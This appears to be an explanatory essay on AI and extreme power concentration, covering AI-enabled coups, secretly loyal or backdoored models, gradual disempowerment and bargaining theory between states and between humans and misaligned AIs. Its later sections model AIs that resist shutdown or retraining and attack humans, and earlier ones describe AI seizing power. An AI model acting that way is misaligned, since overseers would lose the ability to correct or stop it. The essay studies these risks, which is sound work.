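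The United States could soon begin some of the measures that Patell and Guest suggest. It could keep talking to its rivals about its intentions, although a country with hostile intentions could say the same things. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint and give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes. It could also have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave.

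Congress could demand a say before any first strike, but it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-controlled weapons might involve no soldiers and end much sooner. Changing the rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that the United States would soon have them.

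The more ambitious measures would try to make trampling very costly or impossible:

- **Chips held abroad.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States would have to lose enough chips to care, and it might try to capture them during the attack.
- **Weapons that can only defend.** These "active shields" would fire only after an enemy attack. They would have to make up much of the American arsenal, and neither side could be able to fool them. It would be easier to build a weapon that shuts down when it enters another country, because it only has to know where it is.
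- **Automatic penalties.** A device could cut the power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. A false alarm could be disastrous, so the United States would need to be very sure that an enemy couldn't trigger it.
- **AI that cannot or will not help.** Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and rivals would need proof that no secret system existed. An AI could also invent something for peaceful purposes that the military later used for trampling, or help to build a successor without the same limits.

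Patell and Guest think these measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would get a decisive advantage and would want to use it for trampling. They are more hopeful about unsure rivals, whom even partial reassurance might keep from attacking. Keeping chips abroad looks like the most practical of the ambitious measures, because the host country could physically seize them. It would become less useful as the United States built more chips at home, so rivals would need to track the share of chips held abroad as well as the number.

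### Coalitions of weaker countries

Weaker countries can act together against the leader. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a country's allies would be alarmed if it began fully automated AI research, because they would also suffer if it lost control of the resulting AI. Several countries could agree on a limit and threaten to disable any project that crossed it, including one of their own. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a system of sabotage threats can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. A coalition could combine one member's spies with another's cyber forces and a third's control of chipmaking machines.

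The coalition would have to decide how many members must agree before anyone acts. Suppose each of five countries has a 60% chance of detecting a real secret project and a 5% chance of believing in one that doesn't exist. If any of them may attack alone, the chance that someone attacks is 99% if the project is real and 23% if it isn't. If at least three have to agree, those chances fall to 68% and about 0.1%. In practice, requiring agreement would prevent fewer mistaken attacks than this suggests, because allies share intelligence and can all make the same mistake.

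Each coalition member would also prefer that someone else take the risk of attacking. The leader could exploit this by offering some members a deal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to wait until it is clearly winning, then offer China and others non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for not building dangerous AI themselves. A country that expected its partners to accept would have good reason to accept first. Coalitions are therefore most useful if they form early, while their members still have something the leader needs or fears.

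Foreign governments offer less protection against a coup inside the leading country. The plotters could use the government's AI project, so foreign spies might see nothing unusual. Rivals might be more willing to act together against a misaligned AI, since none of them would gain from its victory. But they would have to notice it while it still depended on data centres they could shut down.

### Does somebody have to dominate?

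One argument for letting a leader win is that dangerous technology will otherwise spread. If a hundred groups could each build a weapon that kills most of humanity, and each had a 0.1% chance of using it in a given year, the chance of at least one using it would be about 10% a year and 63% over a decade. On this view, someone must be strong enough to stop all the others, and it should be a country with good intentions. Some people who expect an AI race to produce a dominant power hope that a group of democracies will win it and then press everyone else to accept limits on dangerous AI.

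But stopping a few kinds of project doesn't require control over everything else. *Against racing to AGI* argues for international agreements under which countries check each other's AI development and punish violations, for example with severe economic sanctions. MIRI suggests watching advanced chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor than an AI system's capabilities. Countries could share this work and still decide their own laws, taxes and leaders. Sharing it would also avoid giving one party a monopoly on the technology they fear.

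Joint enforcement would still be difficult. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that few concrete proposals exist, and that penalties would have to be very strong and might have to apply even to fairly small violations. If dangerous AI eventually needed only a few ordinary computers, inspectors would have to look almost everywhere, and whoever directed them would be very powerful. Requiring several independent governments to approve each use of force would help limit that power. The argument from dangerous technology supports some strong common rules, but it doesn't show that one party needs total control to enforce them.

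### Signs that pre-emption is a real constraint

The best evidence that rivals can stop a leader would be the leader changing its plans because of what they might do. It might postpone a training run after a warning, admit foreign inspectors or agree to keep people in charge of AI research. Public threats are weaker evidence, especially from a government that often makes them and rarely acts on them.

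A lack of sabotage is hard to interpret. The leader may be holding back, or its rivals may be unworried, unaware or unable to act. Mazarr writes that American officials assume they can stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. If so, neither government has yet had much reason to test the other. Successful sabotage could also look like an ordinary technical failure, at least for a while.

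Rivals are becoming less able to stop the leader if it moves its chips underground, scatters its projects or becomes much better at blocking cyberattacks, or if new models repeatedly surprise foreign intelligence agencies. An assessor can test this more directly by comparing how long rivals need to respond with how long the leader needs to become safe from them. If rivals would take two months to discover an automated research project, one month to agree on a response and another to disable the project, they need four months in total. They could stop a leader that needed a year, but not one that needed three months. Inspections would help rivals discover a project sooner, and agreeing in advance on what would justify action would help them decide sooner.

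## Whether the leader still needs other people

Even a government with nothing to fear from abroad needs soldiers to obey, officials to process paperwork and workers to keep the electricity on. If enough of them refuse, the government falls, however good its weapons are. Their ability to refuse is the main protection against a seizure of power inside a country, which foreign missiles and sabotage do little to stop.

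### How dependence gives people a veto

One soldier who refuses an order makes little difference, because an officer can arrest him and give the order to someone else. Soldiers can block an order only by refusing as a group. A soldier deciding whether to join a coup mostly wants to know what the other soldiers will do, since he could be killed for backing the losing side. Plotters therefore try to look as though they have already won.

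More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Some needed only a few battalions, because the plotters kept other units from intervening. Mature democracies rarely have coups, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

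Plotters also need secrecy, which gets harder to keep with every recruit. If each person in a plot has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, a plot of five people stays secret about 90% of the time, but a plot of 100 stays secret only about 13% of the time.

Civil servants can resist more quietly, by delaying an order, leaking it or reading it as narrowly as possible. Nagawa (2026) explains in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that they can do this because politicians cannot see everything their officials think and do. Dictators have the same problem, and often respond by promoting loyal people over capable ones, since a general who can win a war may also be able to lead a coup. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) describes the result as a state that governs badly and can't handle crises.

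Workers and taxpayers have a veto because the government needs their money. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. Governments funded by oil often answer less to their citizens, which economists call the resource curse. This isn't inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one.

### What changes when AI does the work

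AI could weaken these vetoes by doing people's jobs or by watching the people who do them. Forethought calculates that if AI used computation as efficiently as the human brain, one AI project could run 1 billion to 10 billion copies by 2030. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they could do the work of 5 billion to 50 billion people. For physical work, the report cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once mass-produced. These robots still can't do most human jobs.

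A ruler would not have to automate the whole country, only enough of the work to get past whoever could stop him.

| Who can refuse | What they can do | What would end their veto |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Refuse to fire, or change sides | Robots that can hold a capital city and obey one person |
| Officials | Delay, leak or ignore orders | AI that runs ministries, or catches disloyal staff |
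| Workers | Strike | Machines that keep food, power and repairs going |
| Taxpayers | Stop producing income to tax | Enough revenue from AI companies |
| AI engineers | Sabotage systems or distort what the ruler sees | AI that maintains and checks itself |

A leader may stop needing some groups before others. AI might replace most office workers years before robots can replace infantry, and a president with an automated tax office would still need the army's consent to cancel an election. But if a few battalions are enough for a coup, a robot force of that size could remove the need for the army's consent while most soldiers are still human.

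Some governments say they want to start by replacing officials with AI. Gunitsky reports that Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These announcements are better evidence of what the governments want than of what AI can do.

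China has already used an AI system, called Zero Trust, to monitor officials. It compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Officials objected, and local governments began to withdraw the system in 2019. Together, the officials could still block it because the state could not run without them. Nagawa warns that AI can now combine records that used to be kept in separate systems, which lets illiberal leaders find and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal.

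### Three ways to an AI-enabled coup

Forethought's report considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. It focuses mainly on the risk that heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI projects would use such systems to take over a country, and it describes three sources of that risk.

The most straightforward way for a leader to stop needing other people is to have AI that openly obeys him. This could happen without a conspiracy. Suppose an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because war seems close. The president is commander-in-chief, so he asks for robots that follow his orders. The designers train them to obey both him and the law, but nobody settles which comes first. The robots may behave perfectly until he gives an illegal order, which they might follow even though human soldiers might have refused.

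Telling AI to follow the law would help, but in a constitutional crisis the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is. An AI would be hard to use in a war if it refused every legally doubtful order, but it could help with a coup if it accepted them all.

A second danger is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. The head of an AI company could order its automated researchers to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and the army could eventually buy one of them.

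Researchers have built models that hide their aims until they get a chance to act. Forethought judged in 2025 that these deceptions were basic, and that planting one in a major AI system unnoticed would be very difficult because it takes a lot of technical work. It would be easier if AI did that work and few people were left to notice. Detection methods should improve too, but an outside auditor may have weaker AI than the company it is checking.

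The third danger is that a few people keep the best AI for themselves. They could use it to hack an army's robots or design secret weapons. They could also use it for ordinary politics, such as targeting propaganda or finding loopholes in the constitution. Many laws go largely unenforced because governments don't have the staff. With cheap AI, a leader could enforce these laws fully, but only against his opponents.

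These routes need very different technology. A robot army can be hacked only once one exists. Building one in secret requires factories and a large lead over everybody else, and both would be hard to hide for long at the rates of industrial growth that now seem likely. A leader who removes checks on his power one at a time needs none of this, so this route could open first. It would also be the hardest to recognise, since many of the steps would be legal.

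Making AI reliable would not remove the danger. In a post about the report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) compare an AI-enabled coup with a takeover by misaligned AI. In both, superhuman AI seizes power, but in a coup it does so for a small group instead of for itself. An AI that does exactly what its operator wants is ideal for a plotter. If the AI were secretly misaligned, it might seize power from the plotters after their coup succeeded.

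Davidson and colleagues think the best way to gain control of the world might be to first take over the country leading in AI.

### Losing power without a coup

People could also lose their vetoes without anybody planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people keep institutions working in their interests both deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and without trying, because the institutions depend on them. Companies grow coffee for people, for example, because people have wages to spend on it. By the paper's figures, about 60% of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

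If AI did most of the work, workers would earn less, and companies would have less reason to sell to them. Each step toward replacing people with AI would make sense to whoever took it. A company that had people check every decision would lose customers to a faster one that didn't. Students would avoid training for jobs that AI was about to take, so employers would find fewer qualified people and use more AI. AI companies could spend their profits on persuading politicians and the public to let this continue.

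People could lose most of their share of income without feeling poorer. Suppose the economy grows twentyfold while people's total income doubles. They can buy twice as much, but if they began with 60% of all income, their share falls to 6%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

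This process would not necessarily give anyone total control. It could end with many companies and governments run largely by AI, none in charge of the others. But it would make a later seizure of power much easier, because the soldiers, officials and workers who might have stopped it would already have lost their jobs.

Hadshar described a mixture of the two in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, elections continue and voters choose whichever candidate offers them the most. Few object, because they are getting richer, but a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. She also said that checks and balances that developed over centuries at human speed may not work at AI speed. For example, a court that takes two years to hear a case cannot do much about a plan that AI systems finish in a week.

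*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these scenarios for assuming that AI progress would continue uninterrupted while people lost power. People who lost their jobs could still elect governments that taxed AI heavily or restricted it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that money from AI would influence politics and culture, so voters might not agree on what to do until it was too late.

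Most pensioners don't work, but they do well in many democracies because they vote, which suggests that people don't need to be economically useful to have power. Their votes count, however, because officials and soldiers accept election results. If machines took over those jobs, the vote would protect everyone less. The argument for gradual disempowerment is persuasive about where the incentives lead, but much less persuasive about how fast people would lose power or whether voters could prevent it. Voters would have the best chance of preventing it early, while the state still needed people's work.

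### Could a company overpower its own government?

Cotra expects that governments will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. If one company got far enough ahead, its own AI might be the only AI good enough to defend against the company. An army that relied on this AI would be in serious trouble if the AI was loyal to the company's chief executive. The company could also refuse to sell its best AI and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

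Cotra is interested in two remedies. One is to require companies to sell any model they use internally, which would give the government and other companies the same AI to defend themselves with. The other is to require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them differently. Outside inspectors would have to check that companies do both.

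Under the sales rule, a company might have to sell a model that was extremely good at hacking, and criminals would want to buy it too. Forethought would have such a model go first to the people who protect critical systems, and only later to others. This seems safer than immediate sale, but it gives officials a reason to keep delaying the wider release.

Linch, a reader of Cotra's article, thought it much more likely that governments would partly or fully nationalise AI companies. Christiano similarly predicted in 2014 that governments would confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets. Companies start from a weak position, since none earns even 1% of world GDP, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

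Recent events partly support this view. In June 2026, Gunitsky writes, the US Commerce Department banned foreigners from using Anthropic's two most capable models. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from all its customers until the government ended the ban on June 30. A government that can do this still has power over the company. But the order restricted who could use two known models, and the government would find it harder to act against a model it didn't know existed.

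Governments may also choose not to use their power. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the job of receiving reports or punishing violations. Auditors who answer to a company's board offer little protection if the threat comes from the people who run the company.

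For now, a government would probably win a fight with an AI company. That could change if the company advanced very quickly in secret, or if the government came to depend too heavily on the company's AI to switch it off. Nationalising the company would still leave power concentrated, because the best AI would pass from the chief executive to a head of state, who already commands an army.

### Estimates of the danger

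The pseudonymous researcher nonplus (2026) estimated the likelihood of these routes in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter that November. It gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, and national leaders take part in most of the routes that make up this figure. In one of the two likeliest, an autocracy gets ahead of democratic countries in AI. In the other, the elected leader of a democracy teams up with a top AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past a government that could see what was happening and had the means to stop it.

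The 23% estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and people solving the alignment problem. If the chance of both happening is 50%, the chance of reaching this outcome in this way is 11.5%. The risk of takeover by misaligned AI would be added to that.

nonplus describes these ranges as wide and says they combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Dividing a guess into smaller guesses can reveal contradictions, but small changes in the smaller guesses compound quickly. If a route has three steps, each with a 60% chance given the ones before, the total is 22%. At 50% per step the total is 12.5%, and at 70% it is 34%. Nobody can reliably tell a 50% chance from a 60% or 70% chance for something that has never happened.

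The ranking of the routes to total control is more useful than the percentages, because readers can check the reason behind it. A head of government already commands the army and police, while a company leader would first have to overcome them. If the ranking is right, safeguards that limit only companies would miss most of the danger, and giving the government control of all advanced AI could increase it.

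### Why automated rule may be harder than it looks

A ruler who uses AI to find enemies has to decide how suspicious somebody must look before the police act. If the threshold is low, the system flags many innocent people, who may become angry enough to resist, but if it is high, the system misses real opponents. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this tradeoff the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

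The problem is severe because real opponents are rare. Take a country of 100 million people with 10,000 who are plotting against the government, and two possible settings for its system:

| Setting | Plotters caught | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: flags 90% of plotters and 1% of everyone else | 9,000 | 1,000 | About 1 million |
| Lenient: flags 50% of plotters and 0.01% of everyone else | 5,000 | 5,000 | About 10,000 |

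Under the strict setting, fewer than one in a hundred of the people the system flags are plotters. Under the lenient setting, a third of the people flagged are plotters, but the system misses half of all plotters.

Citizens also adapt by wearing masks, using coded language and moving to private chats, while local officials manipulate the figures that their superiors use to judge them. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that China therefore swings between tightening and suddenly loosening control. Their main example is its zero-covid policy. Local officials enforced harsh lockdowns for nearly three years, protests broke out across the country in November 2022, and the government announced a sweeping retreat on December 7. The episode is good evidence that excessive control can backfire, but weaker evidence about AI, because people were protesting against lockdowns more than against a computer's mistakes.

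Better AI would probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds, though it could not eliminate them. More importantly, the dilemma matters because rulers need to avoid angering too many people. A ruler whose police and workers were machines might not care if he arrested a million innocent people. The argument therefore describes the limits on today's autocrats better than the limits on a ruler who no longer needs anyone.

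Gunitsky, summarising an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier, adds that somebody has to build and maintain the machines. A ruler who replaced thousands of unreliable officials would come to depend on a few engineers whose work he didn't understand. They could delay a warning or quietly change which threats he saw. Gunitsky compares them to the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who abandoned Nero for a rival. Russia already tries to keep such people. It offered IT workers subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription when they began leaving in 2022.

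The engineers who maintain the AI have a veto, but it may not help the public. They could use it to install another dictator or to demand more money. It could also disappear if AI learned to maintain itself, which a prominent AI researcher told Gunitsky would happen soon.

Most autocracies also have to rent the best AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the UAE's giant new data centre, so Washington could interfere with the UAE's plans to automate its government. This dependence seriously limits countries that are behind in AI, but it would not restrain the leader, which makes its own AI.

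Ordinary people can use technology against governments too. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) reports that protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh used smartphones and social media to help force out their leaders. In Hungary, new ways to reach voters outside state-controlled media helped unseat a powerful incumbent. Over the same years, though, the average score on the paper's measure of digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. The leaders who fell also governed through people who could stop supporting them. Protesters would have a harder time against a government that didn't need anyone's support.

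### Keeping the vetoes

One way to preserve the army's veto is to keep any one person from commanding too many robots. Forethought suggests that different human officers could each control a small group, so that a general would still have to persuade them. Alternatively, orders to a large group could require approval from several people, and a court could block illegal ones. The report also raises the possibility of a ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, and of off-switches that don't rely on the AI's cooperation. Approval rules and off-switches both have military drawbacks, because approvals take time and an enemy might find the switch.

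Buying robots from several companies would help if the companies were truly independent. If three manufacturers used the same AI to design their robots, whoever controlled that AI might control the robots from all three.

AI companies would need protection against their own leaders. They could divide the work of building a model between teams, have several people review all the code, and store a digital fingerprint of the finished model so that anyone could tell if somebody changed it. Outside auditors would need to examine the training data and the model's internal workings, because a model secretly loyal to a leader could pass ordinary tests. Companies may resist these measures, since they would slow work down and expose trade secrets.

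Forethought also wants many people to have access to the most capable AI, including legislators from all major parties. It would share strategic advice widely but keep weapons research under the supervision of several government bodies. A single national AI project would make all of this harder, because nobody outside it would have AI good enough to check its work. Such a project might be more secure against foreign spies and under less pressure to race, so governments would have to weigh those benefits against the loss of outside checks.

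Civil servants need protection as well. Nagawa argues that the laws protecting their independence are out of date now that governments collect so much data on them. A rule against firing officials for their politics is less useful if a minister can search ten years of their records for an excuse.

A determined leader could try to remove these safeguards. Forethought accepts this but thinks that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, and that removing a safeguard would alert others who could object. This is reasonable as long as those others can still act on their objections, so the safeguards need to be in place before AI replaces those people. Powerful people may support the safeguards now, while none of them knows who would end up in charge without them.

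### Testing the safeguards

The best evidence that the safeguards work would come from serious attempts to defeat them. Forethought recommends that AI companies appoint a team to try to obtain models without safety restrictions and to plant secret loyalties, under conditions as realistic as possible. To test protection against the chief executive, the team would need the permissions a chief executive could demand. If the team succeeded undetected, there would be little reason to rely on the written rules.

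Auditors could practise on models in which someone else had planted a loyalty. Finding the loyalty in all of 20 trials would be encouraging, but the auditors could still be missing up to 14% of similar cases, at 95% confidence. They might miss far more if a real plotter had better AI than the people who set the test. An army could run similar exercises in which a commander gave robots a plausible but illegal order, to see whether they refused and reported it.

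An assessor can also estimate the minimum number of people who would have to cooperate to use force inside the country, retrain the government's AI or keep the electricity running during a general strike. If the number for any of these fell from thousands to a dozen, people would have lost much of their power to block the leader by refusing to cooperate, even if no law had changed. The dozen would count as separate checks only if they were independent of each other. If one person could fire all the others, the number would really be closer to one.

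## Whether a settlement beats fighting

A leader that no longer needs anyone's labour or obedience may still prefer a deal to a war, because war harms even the winner. Political scientists use a simple model to work out which deals both sides would accept. It suggests that war between very unequal parties is fairly unlikely, but that the weaker one may get to keep little.

### The range of possible deals

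Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why two sides ever fight. War destroys things, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war ends in.

He imagines two states bargaining over $100. Either can start a war that costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of taking all $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30. These splits make up the bargaining range.

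More generally, suppose everything at stake is worth 1 in total. The stronger side wins a war with probability *p*, and the war's damage reduces its payoff by *a* and the weaker side's by *b*. Fighting is then worth *p* − *a* to the stronger side and 1 − *p* − *b* to the weaker. Both sides prefer a settlement that gives the stronger side a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Such a share always exists if war harms both sides, however unequal they are.

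Suppose the stronger side has a 95% chance of winning, and that by fighting it would lose the equivalent of 2% of the stakes and its opponent 5%. The stronger side will not accept a settlement that gives it less than 93% of the stakes (95% − 2%), so the weaker side keeps at most 7%. Fighting is worth nothing to the weaker side (5% − 5%), so it may end up with nothing in a settlement.

Where a settlement falls within the range depends on how the two sides bargain. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that a side able to make one take-it-or-leave-it offer keeps everything the two save by not fighting. A stronger side able to make such an offer could take the full 100% without fighting.

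| Stronger side's chance of winning | Cost to stronger side | Cost to weaker side | What the weaker side keeps in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 30% to 70% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 10% to 30% |
| 95% | 2% | 5% | 0 to 7% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 5% | 0 to 0.2% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% | 0 to 55% |

As *p* approaches 1 and *a* approaches 0, the best settlement the weaker side can get approaches complete surrender. A weaker country might keep its flag and parliament while the leader decided its defence policy and who could stand for election. If nobody could remove the leader from that position, it would have gained total control without a war.

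In the last row, the stronger side is still 95% likely to win, but it would suffer losses worth half of what is at stake, so the weaker side could get up to 55% in a settlement. A nuclear arsenal can protect a country in this way even if the country would certainly lose the war.

The more the weaker side would lose by fighting, the worse the settlement it will accept. Suppose the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of what's at stake by fighting. The weaker side will insist on at least 30%, which is its 40% chance of winning minus its 10% loss. If the stronger side can credibly threaten a crueller war that raises the weaker side's loss to 40%, the weaker side would settle even if it got nothing. An AI lead that produced more frightening weapons could therefore improve the leader's terms even if it didn't improve its chance of winning.

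Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of what the sides are fighting over. A war that cost the winner $1 trillion would not be worth fighting for a territory worth a tenth of that. But if the prize were the $400 trillion of physical capital in Forethought's example of a company outgrowing the world, the same war would cost only 0.25% of the prize. Many strong countries have decided that a small neighbour wasn't worth a war, but that is weaker evidence about a leader who could win everything at once.

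### Hidden strength

Two sides can fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win. If both states in the $100 example are certain of victory, war looks worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can give them both $80.

No deal is acceptable to both sides if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1 + *a* + *b*. In the 95% example, that limit is 1.07. If the weaker side believes its chance is 15% instead of 5%, the estimates add up to 1.10. The stronger side then demands at least 93% and the weaker side at least 10%, so they fight. If each side stood to lose 20% by fighting, the limit would be 1.40, and the same ten-point error would still leave room for a deal.

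Fearon points out that rivals have a reason to mislead each other about their strength, since a side that seems stronger gets a better deal. This keeps them from simply sharing what they know. AI could make this problem worse. For example, the leading side might know that it could win by using a secret software flaw to shut down its rival's air defences, but have no safe way to prove it, because the rival could repair the flaw if the leading side demonstrated it.

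Hidden information can't explain every war, though. Powell notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually have a good idea of each other's strength. Sometimes learning more makes war more likely. In the 1930s Britain made concessions to Hitler partly because it was unsure what he wanted. By August 1939 it was much more certain, and the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he didn't "see any way of accommodating him."

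### Promises that a stronger party would break

The other main reason is a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer some deal to war, but at least one will later have the power and the motive to break it.

People sometimes give indivisible things, such as a throne, as a third reason for fighting, but Powell argues that this is a commitment problem too. The two sides could draw lots for the throne, with the same odds they would have in a war, and avoid the damage of fighting, but the loser might refuse to accept the result. Drawing lots could even satisfy a party that likes gambling, such as Bostrom's AI that would stake everything on a coin flip, if anyone could make it honour a loss.

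The most important commitment problem for AI makes American promises of restraint less credible. A rising party may promise to be generous later, but its rival knows that once the rising party is strong, it will be able to demand better terms.

Powell works out when the rival should attack instead of waiting. Let *d* be the fraction of the stakes that war destroys, and Δ the coming increase in the rising party's chance of winning. A sufficiently patient rival attacks if

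Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war destroys 20% of the stakes, the rival attacks when it expects the rising party's chance of winning to increase by more than 25 percentage points.

Suppose the two sides are evenly matched today. If the declining side attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the total from then on. If the rising side's chance of winning is about to reach 80%, it will soon be able to insist on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. That would leave the declining side 36%, so it does better to attack. If the rising side's chance will reach only 70%, it can insist on 56%, and the declining side does better to accept the remaining 44% than to fight for an expected 40%.

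The rising side could try to prevent fighting by conceding everything to the declining side in the period before the power shift. In this example, the offer fails if the declining side values each period at more than about 94% of the one before. When AI advances quickly, the period before the shift might last only a few months, and few governments would accept permanent weakness in return for a few very good months.

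Whether a preventive attack is worthwhile depends heavily on how much war would destroy. If war would destroy only 5% of the stakes, an expected shift in power of just over five percentage points is enough to justify an attack. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is enough. Nuclear weapons therefore discourage preventive attacks, while a way to disable the leader that seemed to cause little destruction would encourage them.

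The speed of the power shift also matters. With 20% destruction, a sudden 30-point shift leads to war, but six shifts of five points each need not, because the two sides can adjust the terms after each one. This is somewhat reassuring if AI advances gradually, but a long run of small concessions could still leave the declining side with almost nothing.

Some concessions shift the balance of power. Israel and Syria could not easily split the Golan Heights, because whoever held the high ground would be stronger in the next dispute. A leader in AI could offer a rival half of its profits fairly safely, although the rival could spend the money on chips. A copy of its best model would be much harder to offer, since the rival might use it to catch up and then ask for more.

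Powell describes another route to war that doesn't require a shift in power. Deterring an enemy costs money every year, and a country may decide that one war to remove the threat would be cheaper than guarding against it forever. A leader that had to watch every data centre in the world for secret AI projects might come to the same conclusion.

### People and AIs as the two sides

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to misaligned AIs. He considers AIs with roughly human-level power that can anticipate what others will do. He leaves out vastly stronger ones because the model doesn't apply when one side can crush the other with almost no effort. The AIs wouldn't need a government of their own to fight. They might begin with strikes against the companies that used them, or join a civil war in a weak state.

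He expects the two sides to disagree badly about who would win. Nobody can convert a score on an AI test into a chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. Comparing weapons wouldn't help much either, because a virus that kills people does nothing to a computer. The two sides might also reason so differently that they draw opposite conclusions from the same facts.

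Human overconfidence could be the worst of these problems. Many people may find it hard to believe that they have to bargain with an AI, and so rate their own chance of victory at 100%. No deal would then be acceptable to both sides if the AI believed its chance of winning was greater than their combined costs of war, measured as a share of the stakes. If those costs came to 20%, an AI that thought it had a 25% chance of winning would fight.

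Power could also shift faster than it ever has between countries, because AIs sometimes gain an ability suddenly and might set off an intelligence explosion. By Powell's condition, such a shift gives people a reason to attack early, and an AI that expects an attack has a reason to strike first. The most natural things to negotiate over would also shift power. An AI would soon be in a weaker position if it accepted an off-switch to keep the peace, as would people if they let an AI improve itself.

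Goldstein adds that a war between people and AIs might be hard to limit. Human enemies have often held back at lines both sides could recognise, such as a coastline, a ban on poison gas or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. The economist Thomas Schelling called such lines focal points. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

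Enemies need some symmetry to reach that level of trust. An army may spare its enemy's cities so that the enemy will do the same, but an AI might have no cities or civilians to protect, and its data centres might be in the middle of human cities.

These are good reasons to think that bargaining with AIs would go worse than bargaining between countries, though they don't show how likely a war is. Some of Goldstein's remedies conflict. He suggests giving AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would have a clear border to respect. He also suggests building AIs in many different ways so that they find it hard to cooperate, but sharing a territory would presumably make cooperation easier. His proposals to measure AI abilities better and to limit how fast they grow look more useful, and both would also help with power gaps between countries.

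### Giving AIs something to lose

In Fearon's model the two sides can negotiate, but Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that present law makes this nearly impossible between people and AIs. An AI is the property of the company that made it, which may delete it at any time. Nobody has to keep a bargain with it, and it can't own anything it earns. Threatening to punish it achieves little, because it already expects deletion if its goals turn out to be wrong.

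Their argument is about moderately powerful AIs, which people can't reliably control but which can't be sure of beating people either. In their model, each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them. The payoffs are:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

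If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

The result depends on surprise attacks being very profitable. If a successful attack were worth only 2,500, each side would prefer peace as long as it trusted the other. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs are possible and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

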